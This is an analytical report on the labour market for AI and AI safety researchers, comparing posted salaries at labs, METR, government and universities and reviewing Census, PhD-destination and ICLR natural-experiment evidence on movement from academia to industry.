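METR posted its researcher job on 10 March 2026. In August it was still advertising evaluation work at the same salary, under the title *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. The advertisements would look the same whether METR had hired several people in between or had all its offers turned down.

The number of applications is not a reliable measure of the number of candidates. Job seekers now send out 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*), and employers find it harder to tell who can do the work. A safety organisation that receives 30% more applications than in 2019 may have no more candidates than it had then.

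How much industry hiring crowds out safety research depends mainly on what the people hired would have done otherwise. Suppose a bank hires two ML engineers through identical advertisements. One had never heard of alignment research, while the other turned down an offer from METR to join the bank. The safety field has lost one researcher, but vacancy counts can't show this. The same number of AI advertisements could accompany a large loss to safety research or almost none.

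### Posted pay for comparable work

Advertisements are better evidence on pay, partly because many American employers publish a salary range for each job. The ranges below are for technical jobs that people with broadly similar skills could do.

Four OpenAI research jobs, two on safety teams and two outside them, make a useful comparison. The two safety jobs are *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, which involves studying whether the reasoning a model writes out before its answer can reveal misbehaviour, and *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, a senior post that involves building demonstrations and tests of how models go wrong. The other two are *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, which covers reinforcement learning, and *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)*, which involves preparing models for ChatGPT and other products. A fifth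 OpenAI job, *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* (2026), is close to MLOps.

The natural comparison for Anthropic's alignment and interpretability jobs is its *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* role, which works on the first and most expensive stage of training a model. METR (2026) shows what a well-funded nonprofit offers.

Public-sector and university pay is much lower than in industry. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills. Oxford's usual grade for postdoctoral researchers paid about £39,000 to £47,000 that year, and the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship gave PhD students $37,000 a year.

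| Employer | Job | Type of work | Annual salary | Equity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring models' reasoning | Safety | $250,000–$445,000 | Yes | Aug 2026 |
| OpenAI | Misalignment, senior | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 | Yes | June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning | Other research | $295,000–$445,000 | Yes | 2026 |
| OpenAI | Models for products | Other research | $380,000–$500,000 | Yes | Oct 2026 |
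| OpenAI | Training infrastructure | Infrastructure | $295,000–$445,000 | Yes | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science | Safety | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes | Mar 2026 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability scientist | Safety | $350,000–$850,000 | Yes | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining engineer | Other research | $350,000–$850,000 | Yes | June 2026 |
| METR | Researcher | Safety | $285,548–$503,116 | None listed | Mar 2026 |
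| METR | Cloud infrastructure | Infrastructure | $285,548–$428,581 | None listed | Mar 2026 |
| AI Security Institute | Technical jobs | Safety | £65,000–£145,000 | No | 2025 |
| University of Oxford | Postdoctoral researcher | University research | about £39,000–£47,000 | No | 2025 |
| National Science Foundation | PhD fellowship | Student stipend | $37,000 | No | 2025 |

The two Anthropic ranges that reach $850,000 and OpenAI's range for training infrastructure come from copies of the advertisements on job boards. The other figures for the labs, and those for METR, come from the employers' own listings. Most of the labs' listings are undated, so for these the table gives the dates of saved copies.

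### Safety and other work inside a lab

OpenAI offered the same pay range for its senior misalignment researcher, its reinforcement learning researcher, and its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, a job automating the company's own research. The job monitoring models' reasoning had the same maximum but started $45,000 lower.

The division between safety and other research is also less clear than it looks in the table. OpenAI describes the reinforcement learning job as advancing both "AI alignment and capabilities", so whoever takes it might or might not do work that an outside observer would count as safety research.

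OpenAI's job working on models for products is the exception, with a minimum salary $85,000 above the senior safety job's and a maximum $55,000 above. This fits Aghion and colleagues' argument that firms pay extra when they want researchers to follow a commercial plan. It would fit a shortage of people with experience of training product models equally well, and one advertisement isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

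Anthropic appears to use the same pay scale for interpretability scientists and pretraining engineers. An earlier version of its advertisement for *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* listed $315,000 to $560,000, the same range as for an interpretability scientist in January 2026. By the middle of that year, both ranges had risen to $350,000 to $850,000.

Pay for Alignment Science is less clear. In January, Anthropic advertised $315,000 to $340,000 for this work and $350,000 to $500,000 for building infrastructure to train reward models, which score another model's outputs. By March, the alignment range was also $350,000 to $500,000. Alignment researchers may have received a large raise, or the January advertisement may have been out of date. The advertisements therefore show a large pay penalty for alignment work in January but none in March.

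Jobs with the same advertised salary range can still pay differently. Anthropic's widest range spans half a million dollars, so pretraining engineers could earn far more on average than interpretability scientists even if both advertisements are accurate. The advertisements also don't give the size of equity grants. Still, they show no sign that people have to give up a large part of their salary to do safety research at a lab.

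### METR's salaries and the cost of keeping up

The minimum and maximum of METR's salary range for researchers are both higher than those of OpenAI's range for work on monitoring models' reasoning. METR is willing to pay much more for "very experienced and exceptional researchers". It promises on its *Careers* page that base salaries are competitive with those at top AI labs, and they are, except when compared with Anthropic's new maximum of $850,000.

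Equity is the big difference between pay at a lab and pay at METR. METR lists pension contributions, meals and a wellness budget, but no equity, since a nonprofit has no shares to give. If a lab's equity grant were worth $200,000 a year, a researcher who chose METR at the same salary would give up that amount. The value of equity is uncertain when someone accepts it, so two people with the same offer could reasonably disagree about how much they would give up by joining METR.

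METR has had to raise its pay a lot. An advertisement apparently from around the end of 2023 offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. The midpoint of the range has since risen by half, from about $262,000 to about $394,000, and inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase. At the midpoint, $10 million now pays 25 salaries for a year, down from 38.

Industry demand can shrink the field even if nobody leaves it, because a funder with a fixed budget can hire fewer researchers when salaries rise to match the labs. The higher pay METR offered is consistent with the prediction that bigger safety budgets raise pay as well as headcount, though METR may also have started looking for more senior people.

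### The offers to star researchers

In 2025 a few researchers received far larger offers. The New York Times reported in July that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, about $125 million over four years, then roughly doubled the offer after he turned it down. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description.

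OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million to some of his staff, whom he was trying to keep. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told Meta employees that the claim was misleading and that only a few senior people were getting anything close to that amount.

Deitke's offer comes to about $62.5 million a year, or 124 times METR's top posted salary. A few packages that large can pull the average far above what most researchers earn. If 980 of 1,000 researchers earned $500,000 and the other 20 earned $62.5 million, the average would be $1.74 million, more than three times what 98% of them earned. Newspapers report such offers because they are unusual, and much of the pay is usually in shares that the researcher receives only by staying at the company.

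Offers like these could still matter for safety research if a few leaders of interpretability or alignment teams received them. But neither Deitke nor Tulloch was known mainly for safety work, and their offers do not show what an ordinary safety researcher could earn by leaving.

### Which gap matters more

Pay differs much more between labs and most other safety employers than between safety and other research within a lab. At $1.30 to the pound, the AI Security Institute's maximum salary is about $189,000, which is $61,000 less than OpenAI's minimum, before any equity, for a job monitoring models' reasoning. Oxford's postdoctoral maximum is about a quarter of OpenAI's minimum. Differences in living costs between London, Oxford and San Francisco are far too small to explain these gaps, and several AI companies also hire in London.

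For a PhD student, the typical AI posting, at $177,000, is often closer to a realistic alternative than a lab job, which most new graduates couldn't get. Even the typical posting may require experience. Compared with that salary, a student on a $37,000 stipend gives up $140,000 a year before tax, or $700,000 over a five-year PhD. Because most research leads have PhDs, this gap could reduce the long-run supply of researchers more than any pay difference between teams at OpenAI.

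An applied ML engineer outside the labs, at an insurance company for example, could probably get a raise by moving into safety if they were good enough for METR, whose minimum salary is more than $100,000 above that of the typical AI posting. The obstacle for that engineer is getting the job. METR reports difficulty hiring even at these salaries, which suggests that it doesn't have many suitable applicants.

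The larger gap also doesn't directly measure how many safety researchers the field loses, since an academic who joins a lab's interpretability team is still in the field. The field loses a researcher when someone who would have done safety work at a university or institute takes a product job instead, perhaps because the labs' safety teams had no place for them. Posted salaries give such a person a strong financial reason to leave. Counting those who do requires records of individuals, such as Census data on what AI researchers earn and where they move.

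## Employment and earnings records: where AI researchers go

The best evidence on where AI researchers in the United States work comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked academic papers to Census Bureau employment records and followed 42,000 researchers between 2001 and 2021. Unlike job advertisements, these records show who took the jobs, and they still cover people who stop publishing when they join a firm. The data cover AI researchers in general and don't identify those who worked on safety.

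### Matching papers to payrolls

Papers list their authors' names and institutions. The employment records, which cover more than 95% of American private-sector jobs, list each worker's employer and quarterly earnings. Akcigit and colleagues linked the papers to the employment records in three steps.

1. They searched for people with the author's name living within 50 miles of the institution on the paper. This often produced several candidates.
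2. They found the institution in the Census Bureau's register of businesses.
3. They kept the candidate who had held a job at that institution within two years of the paper's publication.

If a paper is by a Wei Zhang at Stanford and a dozen people of that name live nearby, the third step should pick out the one on Stanford's payroll. The method matched 63% of author–paper pairs. It misses people who live far from the institution they list, and PhD students whose stipends don't go through payroll.

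Here, an AI researcher is someone who publishes mostly in one of seven fields: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, mathematical optimisation or data science. The last two fields probably bring in people who schedule airline crews or forecast sales. Alignment and interpretability papers would mostly fall under the first two, so their authors should be in the data, but engineers on safety teams who have never published are not.

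### Industry's share and the size of the pool

The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019 because their number grew faster in industry than in universities. The number in universities roughly tripled over this period, from about 3,800 to 12,000, while the number in industry rose from 3,500 to 22,500.

That pattern is compatible with crowding in, since the pool of researchers grew enormously while industry pay was rising, but it doesn't show that pay caused the growth. Between the 2000s and the 2010s, the number of AI researchers in industry rose from about 7,500 to 18,000, and people born outside the United States made up almost 60% of the increase. Some of them presumably arrived as students, and others may have been AI researchers already.

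Industry's share of published AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%, even though firms came to employ about two thirds of the researchers. Their share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%.

### Pay at the top and in the middle

The pay gap between industry and universities grew most among the highest earners. The figures below are in 2015 dollars.

| Annual earnings of AI researchers | Industry, 2001 | Industry, 2021 | Academia, 2001 | Academia, 2021 |
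|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Threshold for the top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 | $183,500 | $185,700 |

At the top 1%, the gap grew fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. The equivalent gap for scientists in all fields grew by only 75%, so something specific to AI contributed to the increase. At the top 10%, the gap grew from about $53,000 to $332,000.

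Most researchers are in neither group. In 2011–2021, men earned an average of $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000. These gaps of $65,000 for men and $36,000 for women are less than a twentieth of the gap at the top, but they are a better guide to what an ordinary academic could gain by moving to industry.

These comparisons are also between different people. The best-paid 1% in industry may include executives who wrote a few papers as students, and a well-paid professor could not necessarily get their jobs. However, the records include vested shares and exercised options but not unexercised options or any later gain in the shares' value, so they probably understate pay most at start-ups.

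Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation between 2001 and 2021, while average academic pay among scientists in all fields fell by 0.8%. Akcigit and colleagues think the average in AI fell mostly because the field's growth brought in more PhD students and adjunct teachers, who earn less.

### Who left

The share of AI academics who left higher education each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Most of the rise came from younger academics. The annual rate among those under 40 rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021, while the rate among older academics rose from about 0.8% to 1.1%.

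If nobody came back, a group of 100 younger academics would lose 20 people in five years at the 2010 annual rate and 29 at the 2021 rate. A group of 100 older academics would lose five at the 2021 rate. In practice some do come back, and about 70% of leavers stayed in industry over the five years after they left.

A growing preference for industry may not explain the whole rise. Firms had cut hiring during the 2008 financial crisis, so some of the increase after 2010 was a recovery. A PhD student who is on a university's payroll, publishes a paper, graduates and joins Google also counts as an academic who left. If students became a larger share of the group, the exit rate would rise even if students and professors each left at the same rates as before. The median age of AI academics stayed at 42 throughout, which suggests that this effect wasn't overwhelming.

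The extra academics who left after 2017 joined large, old firms (at least 20 years old, with at least 1,000 employees). The share of younger academics joining such firms each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share joining other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues link the change to a 2017 paper by Google researchers that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Transformers improve with more data and computing power, which big technology companies had in abundance.

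The definition may partly explain the timing, though. Google was founded in 1998, so it would have passed the 20-year mark around 2018, and its new hires would then have been counted in the other category. OpenAI, founded in 2015, would fall in the category that stayed flat.

Some academics work for firms without leaving their universities. The share of AI academics with a second job outside higher education rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, while it hardly changed among researchers overall. The true figure is probably higher, because the records omit most consulting. A professor who spends two days a week at a company still counts fully as an academic, so the exit rate excludes this part of the loss to universities.

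### What changes after a move

Akcigit and colleagues also estimated how leaving a university for industry affects a researcher's work and pay. They compared researchers who made this move with researchers who moved between universities, within the same field, age and year, because people who change jobs probably differ from people who don't. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018. The analysis is an event study, a form of difference-in-differences with a separate estimate for each year around the move. The baseline is two years before the move, because researchers looking for a new job may already be doing less at their old one.

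| Change relative to people who moved between universities | Year of move | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | −25% | −49% | −59% | −65% |
| Patents per year | +242% | +1,233% | +639% | +530% |
| Earnings | +34% | +45% | +57% | +63% |

The number of papers fell gradually, presumably because people were still publishing work they had finished at university, and the decline hadn't clearly stopped by the third year. The chance of publishing anything in a given year fell 30 percentage points from an initial 65%.

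The 530% increase in patents is small in absolute terms. These researchers averaged 0.06 patents a year before moving, or about one every 17 years, and about 0.38 a year afterwards. Their papers fell from 2.09 a year to about 0.74, so they published roughly four fewer papers for each extra patent. The patent estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error from about a 120% increase to about a 1,700% increase, whereas the fall in papers is almost certainly between 57% and 71%.

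The earnings result is a better measure of the financial incentive than the gap at the top 1%, because it is based on the same people's pay before and after they change jobs. For AI researchers, leaving academia raised pay by 63% more than moving between universities did, compared with 23% more for scientists in all fields. Part of the AI premium could still come from students and postdocs taking their first full-salary jobs.

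Aghion and colleagues' theory predicted that researchers who join firms would earn more and shift towards work closer to products. Researchers who joined firms did earn more, and they also patented more, which fits the theory. But a firm may patent an idea that a professor would have published, so the increase in patents doesn't prove that researchers changed what they worked on.

Researchers who left for industry had been publishing less than those who moved between universities, at 2.09 papers a year against 3.39, and earning about 37% less. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that the best researchers leave first, because the leavers were probably younger and paper counts are a poor measure of how good they were.

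The two groups followed similar paths in papers, patents and AI researchers' earnings before the move, which supports the parallel-trends assumption. But if people take industry jobs when they have lost interest in academic research, some of the fall in papers would have happened anyway. The estimates also exclude anyone who returned to a university within about four years, so they describe only longer-lasting moves.

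### Where safety researchers would appear

In this study, "industry" means every employer outside higher education. A professor who left for METR would count as moving to industry, as would one who joined a government institute, a hospital or an advertising company. The professor at METR would still be in safety research, but the one at the advertising company probably would not. A researcher who switched from alignment to medical imaging at the same university would not appear in the data as a loss to safety research.

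Even if all of the safety field's roughly 600 full-time equivalents had been in the United States and in the data, they would have made up less than 2% of the 34,000 AI researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues counted around 2020. Safety researchers could have left universities at twice or half the average rate without visibly changing the overall rate. Repeating the study for safety researchers alone would be difficult because the Census Bureau doesn't let researchers publish statistics on very small groups.

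The data also end in 2021, the year Anthropic started and a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the safety jobs that now compete with universities did not exist when the people in the event study moved. The 65% fall in papers is therefore a poor forecast for somebody who joins a lab's interpretability team today. That person might publish less than at a university, but might also put results in blog posts and technical reports that a database of academic papers would miss.

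Akcigit and colleagues argue, without testing the claim in their data, that universities are well placed to do long-term work on robustness, alignment and safety, which firms may neglect. That is a reason to care about researchers leaving universities.

### New PhDs since 2021

More recent figures cover new PhD graduates. Stanford HAI counted 442 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, 22% more than in 2022. It reported that industry's share had "stayed flat" and that all of the growth had gone to academia. These statements can't both be true, since industry's share must fall if academia takes all the growth, but the numbers behind the chart resolve the contradiction.

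| First jobs of new AI PhDs | 2010 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 76 | 280 | 278 | 288 |
| Academia | 72 | 79 | 103 | 145 |
| Government | 6 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 154 | 362 | 388 | 442 |
| Industry's share | 49% | 77% | 72% | 65% |

The number of graduates going to industry stayed nearly flat, and industry's share fell by 12 percentage points. Academia accounted for 66 of the 80 extra graduates. The report also gives a slightly lower industry share for 2024, 62.75%, based on a total that includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else.

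Between 2010 and 2022, the number of new AI PhDs going to industry almost quadrupled while the number going to academia barely changed, so firms absorbed nearly all of the growth. Federal figures for computing as a whole show something similar over a longer period. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex* and its related tables, in 2004, 206 of 391 new doctorates with job plans were going to academic posts other than postdocs. By 2024 it was 378 of 1,372, nearly double the number but only about half the share. Universities might have hired more people if firms had paid less, but these figures can't show how many.

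First jobs show only where graduates start, and a university could hire more new PhDs while losing more of its existing staff. Stanford HAI therefore goes too far when it says the recent shift in first jobs challenges the idea of a brain drain from academia.

### Why industry's share fell

The reported share of graduates going to industry may have fallen because fewer departments answered the survey. Stanford HAI's figures come from the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of North American computing departments. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* had responses from 141 departments and schools, down from 157 in 2024 and 182 in 2022. If the departments that stopped responding had sent unusually many graduates to industry, the share would have fallen without any change in graduates' choices.

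The Computing Research Association now follows a fixed group of 63 departments to avoid this. Its *Doctoral Programs* puts industry's share of their American graduates in all areas of computing at 63.1% in 2022, 60.0% in 2023 and 54.8% in 2024. The fall was therefore real, at least in those departments, although the figures for AI alone could exaggerate it.

The federal survey of new doctorates supports this and has much better coverage. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports that 91.5% of 2024 graduates completed it. The survey also separates postdocs (temporary research posts) from other jobs.

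| Plans of new computer science PhDs | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a postdoc | 16.6% | 16.2% | 21.6% |
| Taking another definite job | 62.3% | 62.3% | 54.9% |
| Still looking for work or study | 19.0% | 19.9% | 21.4% |
| Industry's share of definite jobs | 74.1% | 74.1% | 66.4% |
| Academia's share of definite jobs | 19.5% | 19.8% | 28.0% |

Almost all of the change happened between 2023 and 2024, since the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reported nearly the same results for 2022 and 2023. The number of people going to industry fell from about 663 to 566, while postdocs rose from about 233 to 335, other academic jobs from about 177 to 239, and people still looking from about 286 to 332. These counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

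Slower hiring by firms explains a good part of this. The number of graduates rose, but almost 100 fewer had secured an industry job. Some of the extra postdocs would probably have preferred a job at a technology company. A postdoc usually lasts only a few years, so they may leave academia later, and it is too early to count them as a gain for universities.

About 145 graduates had tenure-track posts lined up in 2024, up from about 103 the year before. Universities were hiring more tenure-track staff just as firms were hiring fewer new PhDs, so weak demand from firms can't fully explain the increase.

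AI graduates seem to have been less affected than other computer scientists. The number of new AI PhDs entering industry rose from 278 to 288 in the same year that the number for computer science as a whole fell by about 15%. The two surveys cover different departments, so the comparison is rough.

### The rebound in 2025

In the Computing Research Association's fixed group, industry's share climbed back to 61.4% in 2025, and academia's fell from 40.1% to 33.1%. These figures don't separate out AI. Across all the departments that responded, the association also lacked a destination for 578 of 2,093 American PhDs, so industry's true share of them could in principle be anywhere from 45%, if none of the 578 went to firms, to 72%, if all of them did.

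Pay for new graduates didn't rebound with hiring. American employers expected to pay new computer science PhDs 4.2% less in 2026 than in 2025, after a 9.2% drop the year before, according to VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026*. More hiring at lower pay suggests supply had grown. Departments in the fixed group awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, a record and 16% more than in 2024, mostly to students who had started during the admissions boom of the early 2020s.

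So far this resembles Freeman's cobweb model, in which enrolment falls next. New doctoral admissions in computer science did fall by 15% in 2025. But in Freeman's model enrolment falls because students find the subject less attractive, whereas applications rose between 2022 and 2025, from 15,469 to 29,071 for international applications and from 4,444 to 6,419 for domestic ones. Each student may have been applying to more departments, but a collapse of interest seems unlikely.

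The shortage seems to be of PhD places, funding or visas. This could limit crowding in, because high industry pay can attract more applicants without producing more PhDs if departments don't admit them. A limit on places would restrict the supply of research leads more than the supply of engineers.

### Whether the drain is still growing

The share of new PhDs going to industry has probably stopped growing. It peaked in 2022 for AI graduates, and in 2025 the share for all computing graduates was still a little below its 2022 level. But the number going to industry must have been well above its 2024 level in 2025, because a record number of people graduated and a higher share of them chose firms.

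For academics who already have posts, the evidence mostly stops in 2021. Until then departures were rising, and people under 40 left at about six times the rate of their older colleagues. The best recent clue comes from the departments the Computing Research Association tracks, which had 6.6% fewer assistant professors, 1.1% fewer associate professors and 5.4% fewer full professors in 2025. Ninety percent of the departments that responded lost at least one member of staff. Those figures don't show where anyone went, and assistant professors also disappear from the count when they get promoted, as do full professors when they retire. Departments expected to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors the following year, so they may have been able to replace the people they had lost.

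Moves from academia to industry are therefore most common around the end of the PhD and in the first years afterwards, and there is no good evidence that they have become more common at that stage since 2022. They may still be increasing among assistant professors. Because assistant professors supervise students, a few departures could affect safety research more than a similar number of graduates joining firms.

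## Natural experiments: what changes when firms recruit AI researchers

Researchers who join firms may differ from those who don't in ways that the Census records don't capture. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an outside event pushes some people towards industry but not similar people. An editor's decision on a borderline conference paper is a good example, and a professor's departure is a weaker one because professors choose when to leave. The studies that use these events cover AI or computer science researchers in general, and none separates out safety researchers.

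### Computer scientists after the PhD

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed about 150,000 people who published at any of 89 computer science conferences. They matched authors by name and affiliation to online professional profiles, where people list their own degrees and jobs. The profiles don't include pay, but they cover people worldwide, and fewer than half of these people reported ever living or working in the United States.

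| Where PhDs worked three years after graduating | 2005 graduates | 2020 graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 61% | 47% |
| of which tenure-track posts | 26% | 15% |
| Industry | 39% | 53% |
| of which six large technology firms | 5% | 11% |

The six firms are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. They account for six of the 14 percentage points that industry gained. Graduates of the 50 highest-ranked departments moved towards them slightly faster than other graduates, so the firms weren't just hiring people universities didn't want. As in the Census records, though, a falling academic share doesn't mean universities hired fewer people.

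Each AI paper that a PhD student had published by graduation was associated with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of a first job at one of the six firms, compared with an average chance of 7.6%. The number of AI papers was unrelated to the chance of getting a tenure-track job, but students with more papers in other areas of computer science were slightly more likely to get one.

That pattern could arise even if recruiters never read a paper. Students who already want to work at Google may choose AI as their subject and send their work to AI conferences. The ideal way to test whether publication itself matters would be to publish papers at random, and one conference comes close to doing so.

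### Borderline papers at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the three leading AI conferences. Since 2017 it has made every submission public, including rejected ones, with the referees' scores and the editor's decision. Three or four referees score each paper from 1 to 10, and a 6 means "marginally accept". Editors accepted more than 80% of papers with an average score above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. For papers in between, the decision depended a lot on which editor handled them. When NeurIPS, another of the three, had some papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second review rejected 60% of the papers the first had accepted.

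Miserocchi and colleagues studied people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They excluded anyone who had worked at one of the six firms in the year before, which left 5,826 accepted and 11,963 rejected authors. Judging by the number of yearly records, the main estimates use about 5,700 of these authors. They used difference-in-differences to estimate how much more accepted authors moved to the six firms after the decision than rejected authors did.

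A straight comparison would be misleading. The most common score on an accepted author's paper averaged 6.3, against 4.0 for a rejected author's, and accepted authors were already more likely to have worked at one of the six firms in earlier years. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled accepted ones. If p is the chance that ICLR would accept someone with a given set of characteristics, a rejected author counts as

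p ÷ (1 − p)

people. Someone with a 60% chance who was unlucky counts as 1.5 people, while someone with a 10% chance counts as about a ninth of a person. The characteristics included the most common and the lowest referee score, the number of authors, age, sex, education, and jobs and publications over the previous three years. They chose the weights so that the two groups had identical averages on all of these.

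The groups still differed after weighting. The average referee score, which wasn't among the characteristics, was 6.5 for accepted authors and 6.2 for rejected ones. Editors also read the papers and may have noticed strengths that the scores didn't reflect. If recruiters noticed the same strengths, part of the estimated effect is due to better papers rather than acceptance.

### How much an acceptance mattered

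Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The table gives the average effect over the three years after the conference, in percentage points. The last column is the approximate margin of error, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Position in the year before | Effect without weighting | Effect with weighting | 95% range with weighting |
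|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 to 7.2 |
| Students and postdocs | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.2 to 10.3 |
| Other academics | 1.3 | 1.7 | −0.2 to 3.6 |
| Other firms | 0.8 | 4.2 | −1.6 to 9.9 |

Students and postdocs account for most of the effect. The effect on them grew each year and reached 9.4 points in the third. The effect on academics who already had jobs is smaller and less certain, which fits the Census evidence that people leave universities mainly around the end of the PhD.

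Weighting almost doubled the overall estimate, which is a little odd. If the raw comparison overstated the effect because accepted authors were stronger to begin with, weighting should have reduced the estimate. One reason for the increase is that the weights count rejected students more heavily and rejected people from industry less. The effect has the same direction with or without weights, and also when each accepted author is paired with a similar rejected one, but its size depends on the method.

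Some of the effect could have come from people updating their profiles after good news, but Miserocchi and colleagues found that accepted authors did not become more likely to list a full-time job of any kind.

Recruiting at the conference may explain a small part of the effect. Companies pay ICLR between $5,000 and $100,000 for a booth and other exposure. Accepted students and postdocs were about one percentage point more likely to join a sponsor outside the six firms within a year. They were no more likely to join companies that sponsored ICLR only in the year before or the year after, so meeting people in person probably helped.

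The experiment shows who gets hired, but not how many people leave academia. Suppose Google has 50 research jobs to fill and gives one to an author whose paper was accepted, when it would otherwise have hired an author whose paper was rejected. The acceptance changes both authors' careers, but Google still hires 50 people. A student who joins Google after an acceptance isn't necessarily a loss to universities either, since the student might otherwise have joined a start-up.

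### Men and women

Male students and postdocs responded much as the whole group did. They were 1.8 points more likely to work at one of the six firms immediately after an acceptance and 9.4 points more likely three years later, but no more likely to have a tenure-track job. Women were 2.8 points more likely to join one of the firms at first, but the effect disappeared within a year. Instead, an acceptance raised their chance of a tenure-track job by 4 points in the year of the conference and by 7 points over the next two years.

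Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities' efforts to hire more women may explain the difference. The sample contained only about 200 accepted women at this career stage, so the estimates for them are rough. Still, a publication seems to make a researcher more attractive to both universities and firms, and where the researcher goes seems to depend on which is recruiting harder.

### Papers after the move

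The ICLR decisions don't show what happens to a researcher's output afterwards, so Miserocchi and colleagues used their larger set of career records. They compared people whose first recorded move was to one of the six firms with people whose first recorded move was to a tenure-track post, from five years before the move to five years after.

| Conference papers per person per year | All | AI | Other computer science |
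|---|---|---|---|
| People joining the six firms, year before the move | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Change after five years, relative to tenure-track entrants | −0.28 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Change as a percentage | −57% | −46% | −65% |

The fall is large in percentage terms, but it amounts to one fewer paper per person every three and a half years, and one fewer AI paper every ten years. The direction agrees with the Census event study, which used different records and a different comparison group.

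The figure for AI papers is less reliable. Before the move, the two groups' output outside AI had followed broadly parallel paths, as difference-in-differences requires. But in AI, researchers who later joined the six firms were already publishing more, and their output was growing faster. They may have been working unusually hard to get hired, in which case their output would have dropped back wherever they went.

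Tenure-track posts also inflate the gap between the groups. A new professor takes on PhD students and is usually listed as an author on their papers, so the professor's publication count can rise without the professor doing any more research. Some of those students would have written papers under a different supervisor anyway.

Within AI, output fell most in general AI and computer vision and least in natural language processing, the field language models came from. Miserocchi and colleagues offer two explanations. Firms may keep results private in every area, which would explain the general decline. They may also steer researchers towards problems where firms have an advantage, such as training language models, which needs more computing power than a university can afford.

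Outside AI, papers on security, robotics and software engineering also declined. Miserocchi and colleagues worry about these fields in particular, because academics in them check whether robots behave safely and build tools for finding faults in software. They also expect harm to research on the theory behind "black-box" models, though they haven't tested this. Such harm would presumably affect some interpretability work.

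### A thousand missing papers

From these results, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year, and 1,978 in other areas of computer science, because researchers choose the six firms over academic posts. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They think it could be too high if people publish more than usual before a move because they hope to be recruited, or too low if those who moved would have kept raising their output faster than their peers.

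A bigger reason to think it too high is that the comparison assumes about 10,600 people (1,050 lost papers at 0.099 per person) could all have had tenure-track jobs. According to the Census records, American universities employed about 12,000 AI researchers of every rank in 2019. Universities worldwide could hardly have created 10,600 more professorships. Most of those people would presumably have gone to another company, where they might have published just as little.

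Papers submitted to ICLR have about five authors, and if one joins Apple, the other four may still write the paper. If the estimate counts every lost authorship as a lost paper, the true number of lost papers is even lower.

### Who moves, and how influential their work is afterwards

In the Census records, academics who left for industry had been publishing less than academics who changed university. In the main AI fields, however, people who joined the six firms had been publishing at almost twice the rate of people entering tenure-track jobs. Both findings may well be right, because the Census study covers a much wider range of employers, while the six firms can pick from the whole field. For the largest firms at least, the evidence supports the prediction that the strongest researchers leave first.

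*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 paper, apparently the same one, as finding that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than researchers ten years in with average citations. The ratio comes from a statistical model and compares two extremes. If 0.1% of the more senior group left each year, it would imply that 10% of the younger group did.

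*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. An earlier version of the research, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), matched movers with similar academics and found that movers' citations rose at first, but the gain faded the longer they stayed in industry.

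Miserocchi and colleagues found that five years after people joined one of the six firms, the chance that they published anything in a given year that was later cited had fallen by 11 percentage points, from 26%. But their chance of producing an AI paper among the most cited tenth had risen by 0.4 points, from 0.8%. Google's publication of the transformer is an example of a firm releasing work that changed the whole field.

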